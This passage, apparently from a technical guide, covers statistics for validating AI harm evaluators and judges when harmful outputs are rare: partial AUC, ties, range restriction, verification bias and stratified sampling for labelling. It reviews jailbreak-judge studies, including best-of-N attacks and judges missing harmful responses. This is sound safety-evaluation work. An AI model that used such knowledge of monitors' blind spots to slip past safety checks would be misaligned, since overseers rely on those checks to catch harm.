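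Developers who haven't yet chosen a threshold or a budget often use the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the whole curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When harm is rare, most of that area comes from thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be practical. With 9,980 harmless outputs, a false positive rate of 20% means about 2,000 false alarms to find at most 20 harmful outputs.

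Partial AUC keeps only the affordable part, up to a false positive rate of f:

pAUC(f) = (area under the curve from 0 to f) / f

Divided by f in this way, it is the average recall over that range. Suppose one evaluator ranks 10 of the 20 harmful outputs above everything else and scatters the other 10 at random among the harmless ones. A second evaluator ranks all 20 just below the top 5% of harmless outputs. Their scores are:

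| Evaluator | AUC | pAUC up to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Finds half, scatters half | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ranks all 20 below 499 harmless outputs | 0.95 | 0.00 |

A team with time to read 100 outputs would find at least 10 harmful ones with the first evaluator and none with the second, so it would choose the wrong evaluator if it relied on the full AUC.

Partial AUC averages over thresholds, although the developer will eventually use only one. Someone who chooses f after seeing the curves can often determine which evaluator scores best. Software packages also rescale partial AUC differently, so readers need the formula to interpret a reported value.

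### Severity weights and the direction of errors

Every measure so far counts all tail outputs equally, although the tail may contain both a rude insult and working instructions for a poison. Severity-weighted recall gives each tail output a weight w that grows with its severity:

weighted recall = (total weight of flagged tail outputs) / (total weight of all tail outputs)

Suppose 18 of the 20 harmful outputs have a weight of 1 and the other two have a weight of 50, for a total of 118. An evaluator that catches 12 of the milder ones and neither of the severe ones has a recall of 60% and a weighted recall of 10%. One that catches only the two severe outputs has a recall of 10% and a weighted recall of 85%.

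Setting the weights means deciding how many insults are as bad as one poisoning, and reasonable people could differ by a factor of a hundred. The weights also make the estimate much noisier. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², these 20 outputs carry about as much information as three equally weighted ones. It makes sense to fix the weights before scoring any evaluator and to report unweighted recall as well.

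None of these measures shows how far off the evaluator's scores are. Signed error among the worst outputs does:

signed error = average of (evaluator's score − human score) over the tail

Signed error requires the evaluator's scores and the human scores to be on the same scale. A negative value in the tail means the evaluator understates severe harm, which matters when someone averages the scores, adds them up or compares them with a threshold set using human ratings. The average over all outputs can hide this, because scores that are slightly too high on thousands of mild outputs can cancel scores that are far too low on 20 severe ones. In the example by Han and colleagues, the judge scores everything 0.3 points too low, so its signed error would be −0.3 in the tail and everywhere else. That is much easier to correct than an error that appears only among severe outputs.

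Two effects make this measure negative even for a good evaluator. One is regression to the mean. In the earlier example with seven raters per item, a perfect evaluator would seem to understate the apparent tail by 22 percentage points. Measuring the error against a fresh set of ratings avoids this effect.

The other effect remains even with perfect human labels. An evaluator is calibrated if, for each score it gives, the outputs with that score have an average severity equal to it. When a calibrated evaluator has limited information, its scores vary less than the true severities do and are far too low for the worst outputs. If scores and true severities are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, the worst 1% of outputs have an average severity 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, but a calibrated evaluator would score them only 1.31 above it on average (2.67 × 0.7²). Adding points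 to the high scores would fix the signed error on these outputs, but it would spoil the calibration and would catch more harm only if the threshold stayed the same.

### Ties

Many judges score on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, so thousands of outputs can share a score and there may be no unique "top 100". Suppose a judge gives 30 outputs a 10 and 300 outputs a 9. Of the 20 harmful outputs, five scored 10, nine scored 9, and six scored lower. A team that can review 100 outputs reads all 30 tens and 70 of the nines. Depending on which 70 it picks, it will find between five and 14 harmful outputs, so recall@100 could range from 25% to 70%.

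If the team picks at random, the expected recall is

expected recall@B = (a + b × (B − A) / M) / (all tail outputs)

where A outputs score above the tie and a of them are in the tail, and M outputs are tied and b of them are in the tail. Here it is (5 + 9 × 70/300) / 20, or about 36%. An honest report would give this figure along with the range. Many sorting functions leave tied items in their original order, so if the test file happened to list its harmful cases first, the software would report 70% without any warning.

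The developer can also avoid the question by moving the budget to a boundary between scores. Reading 30 outputs gives a recall of exactly 25%, and reading 330 gives exactly 70%. Recall at budgets between these two is not well defined until the judge produces finer scores.

### A judge with a decent correlation and poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much weak local ranking and ties can hurt a judge's ability to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. Developers use a judge this way when they generate a few answers and show the user only one. The paper studies quality rather than harm, but both tasks require the judge to find an extreme item.

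The study took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, all written by Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest score won, with ties broken at random. Landesberg compared the choices with reference scores that came with the dataset, using a measure called recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best possible picks − quality of random picks)

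A recovery of zero means the judge does no better than chance, and 100% means it always picks the best answer. The judge's correlation with the reference scores across all answers was 0.47, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model, and the judge's scores reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's. Landesberg removed these differences by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores. The correlation that remained, the within-prompt correlation, was only 0.27. If scores were jointly normal and free of ties, recovery would equal this correlation, or about 27%.

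Landesberg attributes the remaining shortfall partly to ties. The judge could use 101 different scores but used only about 20, and it gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery in this best-of-two task from 21.1% to 61.2%. The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was easy to reject.

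Direct comparison did not always help. In a stricter best-of-four test, where the judge compared all six pairs of answers for each prompt, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, respectively, so they are weak evidence that direct comparison reduces recovery. Averaging five scores per answer gave a more modest improvement. On 500 prompts, it cut the share with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%.

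A developer looking for harmful outputs can't use the 21% figure. Picking the second-best answer instead of the best loses little, but a missed harmful output still counts as a miss even if the evaluator flagged another that was nearly as bad. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, the outputs in the evaluator's top 1% are on average half as far above the mean in harmfulness as the true worst 1%. That would count as 50% recovery, yet they include only 13% of the true worst 1%.

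The gap between overall and within-prompt correlation does carry over. A judge and a group of people may agree that answers about explosives are more worrying than answers about baking, and that alone can produce a fairly high correlation. A filter also has to separate the dangerous answers about explosives from the safe ones, and computing recall and false positives within each topic shows whether it can. Knowing which topics are risky does help in a search across all outputs, but it didn't help in Landesberg's task because the choice was always between answers to the same prompt.

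Direct pairwise comparison is harder to apply here because 10,000 outputs make about 50 million pairs. A developer could still use it to rank a few hundred outputs tied at the cut-off, once tests show that it improves recall there.

Landesberg also tried recalibrating the scores of five judges, stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, with a drop of 0.3 percentage points. In the tail, recalibration can likewise correct signed error or a threshold that has drifted, but it can't improve recall@B, top-k overlap or partial AUC, which depend only on the order of the scores.

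### Matching the measure to the decision

The best measure matches how people will use the evaluator's scores. If a filter blocks every output that scores 8 or more, the developer should measure recall at a threshold of 8. If a reviewer reads the 100 highest-scoring outputs each morning, the developer should measure recall@100 on batches of the usual size.

| Decision | Measure | Report alongside it |
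|---|---|---|
| Block outputs above a set score | Recall at that score | False positive rate at that score |
| Send a fixed number of outputs to reviewers | Recall@B | The range that ties allow |
| Choose an evaluator before setting a threshold | Partial AUC up to the highest affordable false positive rate | The formula used |
| Compare evaluators when people have only ranked the outputs | Top-k overlap | Overlap at 2k and 5k, to show near misses |
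| Prevent harms of very different sizes | Severity-weighted recall | Unweighted recall and the weights |
| Average or add up scores to estimate total harm | Signed error in the tail | Signed error on all other outputs |
| Pick one of several answers to a prompt | Recovery | Within-prompt correlation and tie rate |

If a developer searched for a harm by reading every output above a set score and claims that the harm does not occur, that claim belongs in the first row. Recall must then be measured at the same threshold used in the search.

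The developer should choose the measure, and any threshold, budget or weights it needs, before seeing the results. With only 20 harmful outputs, each one changes recall by five percentage points, so several evaluators may score so closely that which one ranks first depends on the measure chosen.

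## How the choice of validation set distorts measured agreement

The measures in the previous section all depend on which outputs people labelled. An evaluator that correlates with human ratings at 0.70 across everything a model produces will correlate at about 0.44 on a validation set with half the usual spread of evaluator scores, and 0.89 on one with twice the usual spread. The evaluator's ability to find the worst outputs is the same in all three cases. An evaluator can also look good because nobody labelled the outputs it missed.

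### Range restriction

Employers had this problem long before AI judges existed. To find out whether an aptitude test works, an employer compares test scores with job performance, but it has performance data only for the people it hired, most of whom scored well. Karl Pearson worked out the mathematics in 1903, in a paper on natural selection, and the American psychologist Robert Thorndike later applied it to choosing personnel. His report on how the US Army Air Forces selected aircrew, *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947), has a section on the problem.

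The choice of validation set can reverse a conclusion. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a wartime study in which 1,036 soldiers entered pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. Among all 1,036, every test predicted success in training. Among those who would have met the standards in place at the end of the war, some tests had no significant correlation with success, and one had a negative correlation. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people it let in.

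The same thing happens when a developer validates an evaluator on outputs that it scored within a narrow range. Suppose evaluator scores and human ratings both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.70. The human rating of an output is then 0.7 times the evaluator's score, plus noise. Differences in the evaluator's score account for 0.49 of the variance in human ratings, and noise accounts for the other 0.51.

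Suppose the developer keeps only the top quarter or so of outputs by evaluator score, which halves the spread of those scores. Variance is the square of spread, so the variance from the evaluator's score drops to a quarter of 0.49, or about 0.12. The noise variance is still 0.51, because the evaluator is as inaccurate about each output as before. The score now accounts for 0.12 of the 0.63 total, or 19%, and the correlation is the square root of that, 0.44. If the developer kept only the top 1%, the correlation would be 0.29.

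Thorndike's Case 2 formula reverses this calculation:

R = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the validation set, R is the estimated correlation in the full population, and u is the standard deviation of evaluator scores in the population divided by their standard deviation in the validation set. With r = 0.44 and u = 2, R is 0.70.

Restricted range is a common explanation for disappointing agreement. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, the judge's scores for how actionable the advice was did not correlate significantly with the experts' scores. Both gave nearly everything close to top marks, which left little to rank. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compared human and GPT-4o marking of AI models' answers to Japanese school exams. Across models, the two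 correlated at 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. The paper partly attributes the Japanese result to restricted range, since people marked most models at around 25%. But the Japanese test had only four open-ended questions, so the judge might also have been bad at marking them. Restricted range is an easy explanation to offer for a low correlation, but checking it requires standard deviations from a wider population.

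### Inflated range

A developer can raise the correlation between an evaluator's scores and human scores by adding outputs that are easy to score. Suppose people and an evaluator score 100 borderline answers on a scale of 1 to 10. Both sets of scores have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is only 0.30. The developer then adds 25 obvious refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and both people and the evaluator give every refusal a 1. The correlation rises to 0.75. With 100 refusals it would be 0.87, although the evaluator is no better at telling the borderline answers apart. Adding blatantly harmful controls to a set of mild outputs has the same effect.

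Labelling only the outputs with the highest and lowest evaluator scores also inflates measured agreement, an effect Carretta and Ree call range enhancement. If the true correlation is 0.50 and people label only the top and bottom fifths of evaluator scores, the measured correlation will be about 0.65. Case 2 can correct this too, with a u below 1.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 responses that the researcher had chosen to cover low, middle and high judge scores. Across 25 models, human and judge ratings of how much a model held back correlated at 0.78 on those responses, but at 0.63 when the judges' averages came from all 2,500 responses. The paper is unusually explicit in warning that the 300 responses had a deliberately widened range. However, some of the gap must come from people and judges having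 rated exactly the same responses only in the first comparison.

Differences in spread between validation sets make published correlations hard to compare. In a review of 134 medical studies, Li and colleagues examined 13 that reported correlations between judges and experts. The correlations ran from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. By Thorndike's formula, an evaluator with a correlation of 0.69 would show 0.40 on a set with 46% of the original spread, and would need 2.9 times the original spread to show 0.94. So spread could plausibly explain the low end but is less likely to explain the high end on its own. The studies also used different judges and tasks.

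### What decided which outputs people labelled

The distortion depends on how outputs got into the validation set. If a developer chose them by evaluator score, the labelled outputs at each score are a fair sample of all outputs with that score. The average human rating at each score is therefore unbiased, and so is precision, as long as people labelled all the flagged outputs or a random sample of them. However, choosing outputs this way biases the correlation, recall and false positive rate.

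Choosing outputs by their human label has the opposite effect. This happens when a developer builds a balanced test set from known harmful and harmless examples. Take the evaluator from the first section, which flagged 100 of 10,000 outputs and caught 12 of the 20 harmful ones. On a set with all 20 harmful outputs and 20 random harmless ones, its results would on average be:

| Measure | All 10,000 outputs | Balanced set of 40 |
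|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Precision | 12% | 99% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 80% |

Recall, the false positive rate and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) are unbiased, because each depends only on how the evaluator scores harmful outputs and how it scores harmless ones. A reader can convert the precision to any other prevalence:

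precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

A validation set can measure an evaluator's recall, the share of harmful outputs it catches, only if the harmful examples in the set are typical. If the developer collected the 20 most blatant ones, the result measures recall only for blatant harm.

Teams often choose which outputs to include by topic, user complaints or another judge's score, rather than by the evaluator's verdict or the human label. Any overall measure can then be biased, but results within each topic, or at each score from the other judge, are still unbiased if people labelled a random sample there. For example, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes a human audit of 240 responses that deliberately included many on which automatic judges disagreed. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. If they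 disagree on 10% of all responses and are both right about the rest, their average accuracy is 95%, but it falls to 75% in a set where half the responses are disagreements. The audit also had a distortion in the other direction, because the team compared the judges only on the 132 responses with a clear human label. GPT-4o matched 103 of those labels, or 78%, a figure that leaves out the borderline cases.

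Thorndike's Case 3 formula corrects for selection on a third variable:

R = (r + a × b × w) / √((1 + a² × w) × (1 + b² × w))

Here a and b are the third variable's correlations with the evaluator and with the human ratings in the validation set. The term w is the third variable's variance in the population divided by its variance in the validation set, minus 1. Suppose two judges and the human ratings all correlate with each other at 0.70, and people label only the top 5% of outputs by the first judge's score. Among those outputs, the second judge's correlation with the human ratings drops to 0.48, even though nobody used its scores to select them. The formula restores the correlation to 0.70.

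Using Case 2 when Case 3 is needed usually corrects too little. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated a university that chose among 1,000 applicants by the sum of their test score and school grades. The two were unrelated among applicants, but in one run they correlated at −0.71 among the top 20%, because anyone weak in one had to be strong in the other to rank that high. The test's true correlation with later success was 0.60. When the university admitted only 10%, the Case 2 estimate was too low by 0.14 on average, even after an adjustment for grades, and the Case 3 estimate was too low by 0.02.

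### Why a corrected correlation does not give recall

Both formulas assume a straight-line relation between the evaluator's scores and human ratings, with equal scatter around that line at every score. Even when these assumptions are somewhat wrong, a corrected correlation is usually closer to the true value than an uncorrected one. Carretta and Ree cite a test on 147,288 US Navy scores in which every corrected figure was more accurate than its uncorrected counterpart, though the corrections were less accurate when selection was extreme. Correction is still recommended practice in admissions research, according to *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*.

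The assumptions of a straight line and equal scatter are least believable in the tail. On a scale that stops at 10, the line flattens once an evaluator gives 10 to both a bad answer and a catastrophic one. Scatter is tiny among plain refusals, which nearly everyone rates as harmless, and much larger among borderline answers. If the human label is only "harmful" or "harmless", equal scatter is impossible unless harm is equally common at every score. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, point out that selection also hides how common a yes-or-no outcome is in the population. They filled in the missing outcomes many times, using a model fitted to the selected cases, and got better estimates than Thorndike's formulas gave, though their estimates got worse as selection got stricter.

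A more basic problem is that these methods extend the pattern among labelled outputs to unlabelled ones, while recall depends on whether some harmful outputs break that pattern. The evaluator from the first section orders outputs exactly as people do, except that it ranks the 20 harmful ones as the safest. If people labelled only the outputs in the top quarter of its scores, they would find a perfect correlation, and it would stay perfect after the correction, even though the evaluator's tail recall is zero.

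Even an accurate corrected correlation would not show whether an evaluator catches the most harmful outputs, because evaluators with the same correlation can have very different tail recall. Measuring recall requires labels on harmful outputs, including ones the evaluator missed.

### Verification bias

Developers often have people check only the outputs the evaluator flagged, which lets them estimate precision but not recall. In the running example, people who checked only the 100 flagged outputs would find 12 harmful ones and no misses, because anything the evaluator missed would be among the outputs they didn't check. Recall would appear to be 12 out of 12.

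A judge's precision doesn't show how many harmful responses it misses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 responses, including those the judges hadn't flagged. Three prompted language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but recall between 6% and 65%. If people had labelled only the responses these judges flagged, a judge that missed 94% of the harmful responses could have looked about as good as one that missed 35%.

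Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors order a biopsy for most patients with an abnormal scan and for few with a normal one, so studies of biopsied patients make the scan look too sensitive (sensitivity is the medical term for recall). Begg and Greenes proposed a correction that needs at least some verified cases in the unflagged group:

recall = F × p₁ / (F × p₁ + U × p₀)

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs. Among the outputs that people labelled, p₁ is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, and p₀ is the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful.

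Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a worked example with 500 patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy and 50 of those had cancer. Of 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy and five of those had cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each whole group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

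That estimate is based on five missed cancers. It would have been 77% with two, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, and show that a single missed case would have cut it to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study with 32 missed cases gave a fairly stable estimate.

This problem is much worse when harm is rare. In the running example, eight harmful outputs are among the 9,900 that the evaluator did not flag. If people label 100 of those 9,900 at random, there is a 92% chance that they find no harmful outputs, in which case the corrected recall is 100%. If they find one, it counts as 99, and the corrected recall is 11%. The true recall is 60%, which this audit could not produce. Even with 1,000 labels, there is a 43% chance of finding none. The next section explains how a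 developer can get more from the same number of labels by choosing them better.

The correction also assumes that, within each group, whether people labelled an output was unrelated to how harmful it was. If the labels for unflagged outputs came from user complaints, for example, p₀ would be too high and the estimate of recall too low. When several judges together determine which outputs people see, the developer needs a more elaborate correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* gives one for three screening tests.

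Flagged and unflagged outputs should also get the same kind of human label. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones overstates both sensitivity and specificity. A developer who sends flagged outputs to experts and unflagged ones to hurried crowd workers runs the same risk, because the crowd workers may miss the same harmful outputs that the evaluator missed.

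### A Coin Flip for Safety

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that judges do only slightly better than chance at recognising successful attacks on AI models. The team took 100 harmful requests from the widely used HarmBench collection and tried to get four open-weight models to comply, by asking directly or by using one of four attack methods. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the responses from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They rated 6,642 of these from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. The team then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges.

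People judged 1,437 of the responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT's precision on this mix of attacks was only about 22%. The percentages printed in the paper, 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, appear to be swapped.

One paper gives good evidence that false alarms inflate reported attack success rates. One attack, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response as harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms over 10,000 tries, so the attack would almost always seem to succeed. Multiplying success rates by the judge's precision moved best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful in the paper's main example.

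The study labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so it can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The team explains that most attack attempts fail, so labelling unflagged responses would have spent the budget on obvious refusals. That is reasonable for studying false alarms, but recall could vary widely. Suppose the 6,642 were all the flagged responses from 100,000 attempts. StrongREJECT's recall would be 94% if 0.1% of the unflagged responses were harmful, 61% if 1% were, and 24% if 5% were. The corrected success rates also leave out missed harm, because multiplying by precision only removes false alarms, so an attack whose harmful responses the judge tends to miss would look weaker than it is.

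The results for the other four judges are harder to interpret. The team compared them on a subset of 2,746 responses, in which half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUC (0.5 is chance) between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified as few as 45% of that model's responses to direct requests.

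AUC does not depend on the share of harmful responses, so class balancing does not explain the low AUC. Balancing can raise or lower accuracy. A judge that flagged every harmful response and 90% of the harmless ones would be 55% accurate on a balanced set and 29% accurate on the full set of 6,642 responses.

The first judge's filter probably lowered the scores. It removed most of the easy refusals, as the paper acknowledges, and StrongREJECT had wrongly rated every remaining harmless response as harmful. This would not have affected the other judges' AUC if their mistakes were unrelated to StrongREJECT's. But the other judges' mistakes were clearly related to each other. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three all got wrong. These judges may well share StrongREJECT's mistakes too.

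A rough model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose scores follow bell curves, and the first judge has an AUC of 0.90 and flags 5% of harmless responses. An equally good second judge would have an AUC of about 0.81 on the filtered set if the two judges' errors correlate at 0.5, and about 0.75 if they correlate at 0.8. Under the same assumptions, JailJudge's range of 0.48 to 0.64 would correspond to 0.67 to 0.79 on unfiltered responses with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.77 to 0.85 with a correlation of 0.8. The true correction could be larger or smaller, but a judge that scores near chance on this set could be mediocre or even fairly good across all of a model's responses.

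The study therefore measures how well judges recheck responses that StrongREJECT has already flagged. They seem to do this badly, which matters to anyone who uses one judge to check another. Gao got much better results with a dedicated safety classifier, which caught 97% of harmful responses with a precision of 84%. But Gao used HarmBench's validation set for classifiers, which may be easier to judge than the strange text that some attacks produce. Human labels on a random sample of the responses that StrongREJECT passed would help separate the effect of the attacks from that of the filter.

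The same caution applies to the study's findings on panels of judges (ensembles). The judges' average scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings, and on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong. So a panel can't be trusted to remove one judge's false alarms. The study provides much less evidence on whether a panel would catch harmful responses that a single judge misses, because people never labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed.

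### Questions to ask of a published agreement figure

- **How did the outputs get into the validation set?** If the paper doesn't explain this, a reader can't tell which of its figures apply elsewhere.
- **How spread out were the evaluator's scores, in the validation set and in normal use?** Without both standard deviations, nobody can correct a correlation or fairly compare it with one from another study.
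- **How many outputs were obvious refusals or planted controls?** Agreement on the remaining outputs is more informative.
- **What share of the labelled outputs was harmful?** If it was half and the real prevalence is 0.2%, recall may still apply, but precision, accuracy and kappa won't.
- **How many unflagged outputs did people label, and how many of those were harmful?** If they labelled none, the study has no estimate of recall. If they found only one or two harmful ones, a single label could change the estimate drastically.
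- **Did the same kind of rater, with the same instructions, label flagged and unflagged outputs?**
- **What happened to outputs that the raters found ambiguous?** Dropping them usually raises agreement, and some of them may belong in the tail.

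## Sampling outputs for human labelling when harm is rare

To measure recall, people have to label some of the outputs that the evaluator passed, because labelling only flagged outputs leads to verification bias. Few of the passed outputs are harmful, so labellers mostly read harmless text. How much a developer learns from a fixed number of labels depends on how they choose the outputs.

The simplest plan is to label a random sample of all outputs. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two harmful ones, with a 14% chance of containing none. With two, the evaluator's measured recall can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Finding 100 harmful outputs this way would take about 100,000 labels.

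### Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately

A stratum is a group of outputs, usually a band of evaluator scores, that the developer samples at its own rate. The simplest stratified design has two strata, flagged and unflagged. Suppose an evaluator flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs. People label a random 500 of the flagged outputs and find 300 harmful, which implies 600 among all 1,000. They also label a random 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs and find four harmful, which implies 4 × 99,000 / 2,000 = 198. The estimate is then

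recall = 600 / (600 + 198) = 75%

This is the Begg and Greenes correction again, with labels chosen at random in both groups.

The 75% depends heavily on those four outputs. The number of rare items in a random sample closely follows a Poisson distribution, which gives an exact 95% interval for the average count. The interval runs from 1.09, the average that would produce four or more finds only 2.5% of the time, to 10.24, the average that would produce four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Each find represents 49.5 unflagged outputs, so the 95% interval is 54 to 507 for the number of harmful outputs the evaluator missed and 54% to 92% for its recall.

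That interval treats the 600 as exact, but the estimate from the 500 labelled flagged outputs is 600 ± 30. Taking the worst end of both ranges lowers the bottom of the interval only from 54% to 53%, so labelling more flagged outputs would barely help. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) simulated ways to divide 5,000 labels between flagged and unflagged outputs. Assigning about 20% to the flagged group gave close to the narrowest intervals for recall, but made precision harder to estimate.

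The textbook 95% interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. In Webber's simulations of legal document searches, such intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one real search system with an estimated recall of 78%, the upper limit was 107%. Webber recommends a Bayesian method whose intervals contained the true recall as often as they should in the same simulations. On the example above, it gives about 56% to 90%.

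The estimate of recall is also a little too high on average, because a sample with one miss too few raises it by more than a sample with one too many lowers it. The bias is about one percentage point in this example, but it can be much larger in small samples. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 labels in each group, the true recall was 25% and the average estimate was 31%.

### When people find no misses

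If none of the 2,000 labelled unflagged outputs had been harmful, the estimated recall would be 100%, even though the sample could easily have missed a few harmful outputs. If a share p of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n labelled outputs include no harmful ones, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Here 3/2,000 is 0.15%, or about 149 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs, so the developer could be 95% confident that recall is at least 600/749, or about 80%.

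The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at one end. The matching two-sided interval would start at 77%, which is the figure to compare with the 54% above.

Webber points out that developers who report only a point estimate have an incentive to label fewer outputs, since a small sample is less likely to contain a miss. Reporting the lower bound as well removes this incentive. If developers label 200 outputs and find no misses, the estimate is still 100%, but the lower bound is only 29%.

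Showing that an evaluator has very high recall takes many labels. To show a recall of at least 95%, people would have to label about 9,400 unflagged outputs and find nothing harmful, even in the best case. An evaluator with a true recall of 99% would pass that test only 56% of the time, because it would have missed about six harmful outputs and the sample would often include at least one of them.

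More labels narrow the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that people keep finding misses at the same rate:

| Unflagged outputs labelled | Misses found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 35% to 99% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 54% to 92% |
| 8,000 | 16 | 65% to 84% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 69% to 81% |

Going from 2,000 labels to 8,000 halves the width of the interval.

### Dividing the unflagged outputs by score

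Splitting outputs into only two strata improves the estimate of recall only slightly. The example has a prevalence of about 0.8%, so a simple random sample of 2,500 outputs would contain about 15 harmful outputs that the evaluator caught and five that it missed. That gives an interval for recall of 51% to 91%, which is hardly worse than the interval from the two-stratum design. The two-stratum design mostly improves the estimate of precision. Misses are still scarce among the 99,000 unflagged outputs, so the developer needs a way to find more of them.

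The evaluator's own scores can help, because many misses may score just below the threshold. Suppose 4,000 of the unflagged outputs are near misses of this kind and contain 150 of the 198 harmful ones, while the other 95,000 contain 48. Neyman allocation, the classical rule for sharing labels among strata, gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to

Nₕ × √(pₕ × (1 − pₕ))

where Nₕ is the number of outputs in stratum h and pₕ is the share of them that is harmful. Harm is 74 times as common in the near-miss stratum, so it is tempting to spend most of the labels there. But the other stratum is so large that Neyman allocation gives it about 1,475 of the 2,000 labels. The standard error of the estimated recall falls from about nine percentage points to six. A developer who didn't divide the unflagged outputs would need about 4,700 labels to do as well.

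The rule needs pₕ, which nobody knows before labelling. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates it from the judge's scores, and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also approximates the rule. Estimating from scores is risky when a judge is overconfident. In one stratum of the first study, the judge's scores were so close to 1 that they implied almost no variation, and the stratum's quota fell from 25 labels to five. Similarly, if an evaluator's scores for some kind of harm were confident but wrong, fewer of those outputs would be labelled. A small pilot round and a minimum quota for every stratum reduce this risk.

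Dividing the outputs badly wastes labels but does not bias the estimated number of misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this design for online platforms that have to report their recall under European law, and notes that the estimate stays unbiased even if the classifier is inaccurate or unfair. This is because people still decide which outputs are harmful, and the classifier only affects how often they check outputs from each group.

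### Weights, and how one output can dominate

Designs with many strata, or with a different chance of selection for every output, need a general formula. If output i had a probability πᵢ of getting a label, it stands for 1/πᵢ outputs. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of harmful outputs is

total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled outputs, and yᵢ is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if not. Recall is this sum over flagged outputs divided by the sum over all outputs. In the example, πᵢ is 0.5 for flagged outputs, so each find counts as 2, and 2,000/99,000 for unflagged ones, so each find counts as 49.5. The totals are unbiased as long as every output had a known chance of selection above zero. No weight can make up for outputs that had no chance.

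Leaving out the weights can greatly inflate precision. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models can spot money laundering, includes all 1,251 illicit transactions from a set of about a million and a sample of two legitimate ones for each. A model that flagged everything would have a precision of 33% on this sample, but only 0.12% with the weights included. Seven language models had a weighted precision close to 0.12%.

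Weighting can also make the result depend on a single output. Suppose the developer ignores Neyman allocation and spends 1,900 labels on the 4,000 near misses, leaving 100 for the other 95,000 outputs. Each harmful output found in the larger stratum then counts as 950. About 95% of the time, the 100 labelled outputs include nothing harmful, and the estimated recall is about 80%. The other 5% of the time, they almost always include one harmful output, and the estimate is about 35%. The true recall is 75%. The estimated number of misses is correct on average, but no single study would produce an estimate close to the true number.

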